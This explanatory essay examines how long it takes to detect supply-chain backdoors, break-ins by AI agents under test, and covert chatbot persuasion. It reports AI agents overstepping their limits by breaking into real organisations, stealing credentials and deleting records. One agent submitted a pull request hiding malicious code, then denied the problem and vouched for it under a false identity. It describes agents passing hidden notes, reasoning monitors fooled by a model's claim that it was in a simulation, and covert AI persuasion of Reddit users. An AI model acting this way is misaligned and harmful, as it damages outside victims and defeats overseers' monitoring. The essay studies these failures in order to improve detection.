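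By then the backdoor had reached Debian's development versions and test versions of Fedora, another Linux system. Freund noted that few systems had adopted the two bad releases, and that most of those were pre-release versions. On the day Freund reported the backdoor, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu, which many servers run, to adopt version 5.6.1. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* concludes that the compromised software never did any damage. The known consequence was cleanup work. Debian, for example, stopped building software while it reinstalled its build machines.

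The backdoor might also have failed without anyone learning that it existed. On 29 February, a developer proposed removing the link between the XZ code and a library that SSH loads on these systems, as part of an effort to make the library smaller. The library's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. If Linux systems had adopted it before the backdoored release, the backdoor into SSH would apparently have been useless, and Freund would have had no slow logins to investigate.

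Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The project's Git history, the kind of provenance record that the Vibe Security Radar relies on, identified the account responsible but not the person behind it. The record was also incomplete, because one part of the backdoor was in the release files that users download but not in Git. Git also records whatever name the committer enters, and one sabotaged change from 28 February lists Collin as the committer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he probably missed a subtle typo in it, but does not rule out that somebody forged his name. After the announcement, GitHub disabled the project's page, which broke Freund's links to the commits. Patrakov (2024) reposted them from a surviving copy in a reply on the same mailing list.

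### The agent's pull request in July 2026

*Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

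Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic cybersecurity model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these counts to compare the models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one agent.

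In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It submitted a pull request that combined a genuine bug fix with hidden malicious code, apparently expecting the compromised program to reach a machine in the simulated network. When someone publicly objected, the agent denied that anything was wrong, altered its earlier work and used a second false identity to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected the pull request.

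An outsider objected to the malicious code before the maintainer did, though AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 failed internship applications when he noticed the code and posted a warning, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Replies from the two accounts made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then confirmed his suspicion by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

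The institute noticed separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Staff found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The first unsanctioned actions dated from 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and several similar incidents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for behaviour it had missed.

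The test conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them which uses of the internet were prohibited. Gooding adds in *UK Cyber Test* that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions prohibited the intended way into the network. Some agents still overstepped when their instructions were correct.

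Later analysis suggests that the attack was not a fluke. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These percentages apply to one situation with the safeguards off, so they don't show how often agents would try this in ordinary use.

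Attribution was easy for AISI because it had the transcripts of all 122 runs, about 213,000 messages. Demir believed he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. Without AISI's logs, investigators would have had little more than accounts with invented names, as they did with Jia Tan.

A case from the same year shows that outsiders can take months to attribute an attack. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes a campaign that published more than 2,000 packages in May on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby language. The library's maintainers noticed at the time and suspended new registrations. About four months later, in mid-September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that researchers believed OpenAI's agents were responsible.

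### If the maintainer had accepted the code

The project is a network scanning tool. According to The Hacker News, the malicious code would have compromised anyone who worked on it or later downloaded its installer. Unlike the XZ backdoor, this code did not need a secret signal to activate, so the harm would have started as soon as somebody ran it.

If the maintainer had merged the pull request, AISI would probably still have limited the damage. The Tor traffic would have raised the same alert on 28 July, and staff would have found the pull request. The compromised version would have been available for a few days at most before they could warn the project. That protection existed because the organisation running the agent had kept transcripts and wanted to stop it. If a criminal had been running the agent, users would have had to discover the problem themselves.

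Some planted code does get through, and how long it lasts varies widely. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where no human reviewed it first. The package ran on 15 real systems within an hour. In October 2026 an unknown attacker published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered version was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them.

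Other backdoors last much longer. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a consultancy that checked its customers' routers in November 2026, after an attack on the manufacturer, and found an older, unrelated backdoor on 49 of them. Someone had been installing it in batches since September 2025, so the oldest copies had gone unnoticed for about 14 months, and nobody has worked out how they got there.

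The attacks detected soonest acted at once on many machines, so many people had a chance to notice them. An attacker who wants lasting access therefore has reason to use a backdoor rarely and against few targets, though each target may still suffer serious damage.

### How often review finds planted flaws

A detection rate is the share of planted flaws that a check finds. Researchers can't calculate it from real attacks because they don't know how many planted flaws remain undiscovered. Instead, they have to plant a known number of flaws and count how many the check finds.

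The AISI incident was accidentally a test of this kind, with a single planted flaw, because the institute's transcripts would have revealed the pull request even if nobody on GitHub had objected. Human reviewers caught the flaw, but a single catch is very weak evidence of how reliable review is. A review process that finds only one planted flaw in twenty would still have a 5% chance of catching the first one. The PyPI package is a second such test, since Anthropic could also trace it in its own records. In that case, automated scanners installed the package before anyone stepped in.

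XZ Utils can't count towards a rate, because we know about it only because somebody found it. It does show how specific checks performed. Several Linux projects packaged the bad releases without anyone spotting the backdoor in the code. An automated memory checker did raise errors, but for more than three weeks nobody connected them with an attack. Jia Tan had also interfered with the automated testing that Google provides for open-source projects. In 2023 Jia Tan arranged to receive its bug reports and switched off, during these tests, a feature that the backdoor would later use. (The second change may have been innocent.)

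AI reviewers might do better, and Demir's use of Claude is a small example. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's findings, but nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so its detection rate is unknown. The flaws it found were also mostly accidental ones that their authors had not tried to hide.

An automated checker that catches most malicious code may still be of limited use if it raises many false alarms. Suppose one pull request in 10,000 is malicious, and a checker catches 90% of malicious pull requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Maintainers would have to examine about 110 harmless pull requests for every malicious one they found. The curl project's experience with unfounded bug reports suggests that few volunteers would keep that up for long.

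People who work on open-source software often credit its openness with stopping the XZ attack. In Westbrook's *The XZ Attack and Digital Infrastructure Insecurity*, a co-author named Perry takes this view and Westbrook disputes it. Perry's view has some merit. Once Freund became suspicious, he could read the source code, compare it with the release files and locate the backdoor himself. Debian withdrew the bad version the same day he reported it. With a closed product, he might have had to report a half-second delay to the manufacturer and hope that someone took it seriously. Similarly, Demir could read the agent's proposed change only because the project was public.

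But neither Freund nor Demir was looking for backdoors. Freund was investigating slow logins, which a more careful attacker could have avoided, and Demir was trying to improve his CV. AISI itself judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Openness clearly made both suspicions quick to check, but I think the sceptics are right that we can learn almost nothing from XZ about how often anyone becomes suspicious in the first place, since a backdoor that nobody suspected would not be on the list.

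AI agents may also increase the number of attempts that reviewers face. Jia Tan needed 14 months to gain direct access to one project. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent that opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had submitted 103 pull requests to 95 projects, some prominent. Maintainers merged several. Nothing indicates that the code was malicious, and having a patch merged gives a contributor far less access than becoming a maintainer. But if an agent planted one flaw in each of 95 projects and reviewers caught 95% of them, about five would get through, and the chance of catching them all would be less than 1%.

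## Break-ins by AI agents that went unnoticed for months

In 2026, AI agents under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into computers at several outside organisations and copied data. Unlike a backdoor, which can sit unused for years before it harms anyone, these break-ins did harm almost immediately. The developers had stored records of what the agents did, but some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months because nobody was searching the records for them.

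The gym's bookkeeper noticed the loss before anyone opened the activity log. Most victims of these break-ins noticed nothing, so the first suspicion had to come from someone reading the log.

### How one break-in led to the discovery of others

The exception was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems on 9 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. The recognition delay was therefore about four to seven days. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other systems).

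OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face later than Hugging Face did. It did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission. Acting on these earlier signs might have prevented the break-in.

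On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and found three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to find information hidden in a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, it did have access, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, which was discovered later and dates to January.

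| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems (the fourth incident) |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 stored test runs and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
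| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes an account of all four |

A break-in in April took between 85 and 114 days to detect, depending on which day it happened. The search took about one day of that. The January incident took six to eight months to detect. The disclosure delay for the first three incidents was short, at three days for the organisations and six for the public.

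Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. So if Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, the April break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, which did not require knowing who had made it or why. By then 15 systems had run the package, including one belonging to a security company that installs packages to scan them. The agent went on to enter that company's systems too. Removing the package did nothing about this second break-in, which Anthropic discovered only during its review.

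The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Each agent stopped when its run ended, after roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so the damage did not keep growing until somebody noticed, as the gym's overcharges did.

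The delay did harm in other ways. Irregular had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left each connected to the internet. If someone had read the January transcript in January and checked the other tests for the same mistake, the later three incidents would probably not have happened. In the meantime, at least two of the organisations also had no particular reason to change their stolen credentials.

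### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show how long it took to notice the breach and how long it then took to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

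| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the agency confirmed the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

The first stage is the recognition delay. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and had written it up by 12 August. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in American time.) Services Australia had noticed nothing in those 54 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

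The second stage is OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. The two stages total 83 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and other reports give 84 days, which is the count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI said it spent the second stage "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time, and OpenAI had far more runs to examine than Anthropic. But Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days of identifying its first incidents, while its analysis was still at an early stage. OpenAI could have sent a similar preliminary warning.

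The email also went to a public mailbox for security tips, which attracts hoaxes and which the agency checked once a day. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. Meanwhile, on 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework sets a slower process for cases that affect outsiders.

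The known damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. However, the weakness that let the agent in remained afterwards, and somebody else could have used it. The agency didn't know about the weakness, so OpenAI's delay in disclosing it also delayed the repair. Repairs were under way by 14 September, about a month after OpenAI had documented the breach.

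### Connecting a break-in to an AI agent

Victims and developers hold different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July describes the model as still unknown. OpenAI had records of the agents' work and knew of a break-in on its own network, but it apparently connected this with Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Identifying the agents as OpenAI's then took at most five days.

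In the other cases no victim had raised an alarm, so the developer had to find the break-ins from its own transcripts. A complete transcript shows what an agent did because it records each command the agent gave and each reply it received, but a reader also has to know which of the systems it reached were real. Good tests contain realistic companies and networks, and in one of Anthropic's tests the fictional target had the same name as a real firm. Someone who believed the test was sealed off could have read the transcript and mistaken a real break-in for a successful exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review in July.

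The agents' own explanations of their actions were unreliable. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. It revised this view in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

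An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But when the researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack. The transcripts showed within a day which models had broken in, but the reasons took weeks to investigate and are still partly uncertain. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That would not have helped in the UK institute's test, where agents had internet access by design.

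### Searching old transcripts with a new question

Unlike a live monitor, stored transcripts let investigators check months later for something nobody was looking for at the time. When the agents broke in, the tests were meant to measure how well models could attack a simulated network. On 23 July, Anthropic set out to learn whether any model had reached the real internet, and it could tell from the old transcripts. The UK institute made similar use of its older transcripts after its own incident.

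How long detection takes also depends on which transcripts people search. Anthropic's first review covered the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The company had overlooked another set of runs with internet access, which included the January incident. Staff came across this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

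Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, model training and other sources. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that no others remain, because a search that catches 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about these incidents, so others may be harder to spot. In October, Anthropic reported further improper actions on real websites, which it considered limited in impact. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.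 The message was classified as spam and never reached the investigation.

A retrospective search can find these incidents only if the transcripts still exist. Anthropic says it generally stores them for benchmark tests. If it had deleted them after 90 days, a search on 23 July would have found nothing from before 24 April and would have missed the January incident. A short retention period also makes detection look faster than it is, because the slowest cases can no longer be found.

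The number of transcripts is another obstacle. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need more than 17 years without a break. Developers therefore have to rely on AI reviewers, which can also make mistakes.

Privacy makes it harder to keep transcripts of customers' use than of internal runs. OpenAI's review covered test and training runs, and the collections Anthropic names are also internal. Customers' transcripts may contain medical details or trade secrets, and some customers will want them deleted promptly. Keeping them for years would help investigators but would also create a large store of private information for someone to steal or misuse. A break-in by a customer's agent might therefore be much harder to find months later. Confidentiality also limits outside checks on the incidents already found. In July, Anthropic promised to publish a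 lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident but held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

### Whether monitoring would catch the next break-in

Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since tried several monitors on the incidents, and its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those in one mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. Like the UK institute, Anthropic had run its tests without such safeguards.

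A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. An AI reviewer can make the same mistake as a human who believes the test is sealed off. Checking the addresses an agent contacts is safer in this respect, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

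An alert also doesn't help if people misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff apparently did on 27 June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes plans for better monitoring and a centralised incident response process.

There is dispute over how far Anthropic's monitoring can be trusted more generally. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about is likely to be mitigated. The company also concedes that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. That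 would weaken the company's confidence that models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited rather than because of the safeguards. They are not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

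Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They were judging the risk of catastrophe, so they did not estimate how often the monitors would miss a break-in like those of 2026. Anthropic's own trials don't establish that rate either, because they used incidents the company already knew about. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents separately, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

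## Slow persuasion by a chatbot over eight weeks

When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the transcript contains the break-in, and investigators can find it months later if they know what to look for. A chatbot that slowly changes its users' political opinions may not leave such clear evidence, because each reply can be accurate and polite. The users may not notice that their views have changed, and some would have changed anyway because of the news or their friends.

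In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much a chatbot can change people's views through covert persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

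Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If 100 people lined up in order of attitude, a shift of 0.034 would move someone in the middle by about one place, and a shift of 0.36 by about 14. On a yes-or-no policy question, the two effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

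### Why covert argument did so little

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. In an open conversation, everyone receives the message. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up its topic, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never mention economic policy.

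The small average could therefore hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the topic came up for only one participant in ten, and the chatbot moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as the open conversation did. The average for the whole group would be 0.034. If the topic came up for everybody, the covert arguments were weak. The difference matters when applying the result elsewhere, because some people discuss politics with a chatbot every day.

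Covert argument also leaves less room for evidence, which seems to account for most of the persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against champion debaters in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

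*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, supports the same conclusion. Of the variations it tested, only telling the AI to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. If the same holds for economic policy, secrecy alone doesn't explain the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Part of the gap probably arises because a chatbot can't present enough of its case when it has to fit it into an answer about something else.

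### How many people a study needs

The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect, the significance level and the power. Researchers usually set the significance level at 5%, which means they accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They usually set the power at 80%, which means the study has an 80% chance of passing this test if the effect is real.

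With *n* people in each of two groups, the gap between the group averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. A result is significant at 5% if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

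*n* = 2 × 2.8²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

Because the effect is squared, one that is a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also ask them about the policy beforehand. Much of the variation in the final answers comes from differences that existed before the study, and researchers can use the earlier answers to subtract it. How much they can subtract depends on the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 0 if the earlier answers don't help predict the final ones and 1 if they predict them perfectly. At a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation, so the study needs only 36% as many people.

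| What the study has to detect | People per group | With an earlier measure correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The open conversation (0.36) | about 120 | about 45 |
| The covert chatbot (0.034) | about 13,600 | about 4,900 |
| The covert chatbot, when the topic could be any of 100 | about 32,300 | about 11,600 |

The bottom row is closest to a real investigation, because someone who only suspects a chatbot of slant would have to test many topics. Velez and colleagues knew which policy their chatbot was arguing about. At 5% significance, testing 100 topics would produce about five false alarms even if the chatbot had no effect. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05% and raises the number of people needed.

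If the three groups in the experiment were equal, each had about 1,050 people. That is more than enough to measure the effect of the open conversation, but too few to measure the covert effect precisely. If the analysis adjusted for an earlier measure that correlated at 0.8 with the final one, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the true covert effect could be zero or as large as 0.085. The experiment would miss a real effect of 0.034 about three times in four. Even 0.085 is less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect, so the finding that covert argument was much weaker looks safe.

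### Why ordinary use has no comparison group

A company with 100 million users could easily find 13,600 people for each group. But if it gives everyone the same model, it has no comparison group. Suppose support for a higher minimum wage among its users rises from 50% to 53% in a year. The chatbot may have caused one point of that rise and the news the other two, or the chatbot may have caused none of it.

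To find out whether the chatbot changed users' opinions, the company would have to keep a random group of users on a different version and survey both groups for months, as in a medical trial. Comparing users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones, wouldn't be enough, because people choose how much they use a chatbot. The company would also have to choose the survey questions before it knew which opinions the model was affecting.

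Public opinion polls can't replace the experiment. To detect a change from 50% to 51% with the same power and significance, pollsters would need about 39,000 people in each of two polls, and they still wouldn't know what caused the change. They might also miss large changes in individual views. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If both groups were the same size and moved equally far, average support would not change.

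Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, whereas outside researchers can study at least part of what a social media platform shows people. An outside audit of a chatbot may have to rely on users who donate their data.

Users are also unlikely to report a chatbot's slant. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* reports on a Rutgers University study of about 40 million messages from some 74,000 people in the United States. In conversations about politics, law and government, users objected to the chatbot's answer 1.6% of the time and asked for evidence 0.22% of the time. These figures suggest that a company waiting for complaints about slant would receive few. They don't show that users were gullible, because most of the answers may have been good.

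### How quickly the effect fades

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a short conversation moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month in the United States, and about half in Britain, where a companion study had tested persuasion on political issues.

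*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives somewhat lower figures for Britain. A month after people talked to GPT-4o about a political issue, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. A poll that records only which side people are on would miss this change.

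The open conversation came at the end of the eight-week experiment, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of most of the covert arguments. If that effect shrank to between a third and a half of its original size over the following month, it would be 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations, still at least three times the covert effect.

Fading also affects whether slow persuasion adds up over a longer period. Suppose a chatbot's conversations have the same effect every month, and half of each month's effect is gone a month later. If what remains keeps halving, the total can never exceed twice one month's effect. After eight weeks, the total would already be three quarters of that limit, so a shift of 1 percentage point at that stage could grow to about 1.3 at most. But if the half that survives the first month is permanent, the shift would pass 4 points within a year. A single follow-up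 at one month can't distinguish these cases.

Late detection is also harder because the effect fades. If researchers began measuring a month after the chatbot stopped arguing, and half of the effect remained, they would need four times as many people. If a third remained, they would need nine times as many, or about 44,000 per group even with the earlier measure.

Once someone has recognised the problem, it may be fairly easy to repair. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections could reverse the effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive on economic misconceptions when a short message warned participants beforehand that it was biased against their party. This contrasts with the warning in *Just the Facts*, possibly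 because people mind a hostile source more than a persuasive one. To correct people afterwards, however, a company needs the transcripts to find out whom its chatbot misled and about what.

### Slant that nobody intended

The chatbot in the eight-week experiment had instructions to argue. An ordinary chatbot might favour one side because of its training, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

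*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares these two situations. A model explicitly told to argue for a side clearly moved people towards it. When the same model gave information as it normally would, it had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is good evidence against large accidental effects, but it can't exclude every smaller one, and the sample-size figures show how hard it would be to exclude an effect of 0.034.

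Measuring slant in a chatbot's answers takes far fewer people than measuring changes in opinion. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers of 167 ChatGPT users in five American states with close Senate races. Each user's account received the same election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

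Memory changed ChatGPT's answers slightly more than they vary from one attempt to the next. The change leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the answers were no more partisan overall. When people asked whom they should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. The researchers call these results preliminary.

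An audit like this could find a slant during the onset delay, before it had changed anyone's opinion. But the auditors have to ask about the right subject, and questions about Senate candidates would not reveal a chatbot that argued covertly about one economic policy. Slanted answers also don't prove that anybody changed their mind, as the null result for uninstructed models shows.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

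In one well-documented case, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than 30 AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit for four months without disclosing that the accounts were AI. The accounts posted 1,532 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses these comments.

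For each reply, the researchers had language models write sixteen candidates, had another model choose the most persuasive, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as being a trauma counsellor. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them.

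| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The accounts start to post |
| March 2025 | The experiment ends |
| 17 March 2025 | The researchers tell the forum's moderators |
| 26 April 2025 | The moderators tell the public |

The experiment came to light after about four months, when the researchers themselves sent a message about it. The forum's users learned of it 40 days later. The comments were public throughout, and the forum's members enjoy picking arguments apart, but the objections came only after the experiment was over. Private conversations with a chatbot get less scrutiny than these comments did.

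The confession identified the researchers responsible. They had used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but the public archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not say whether one model's comments were more manipulative than the others'.

The damage is also uncertain. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so some people said the AI had changed their minds. Other members might have persuaded them anyway, and nobody knows how many of the changes lasted. The people who awarded deltas had also asked for counterarguments, which makes the setting closer to the open conversation than to the covert chatbot. But the accounts also did harm by lying to people about who they were. That would have been wrong even if they had persuaded no one, and Reddit banned all of the accounts.

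### Whether one percentage point matters

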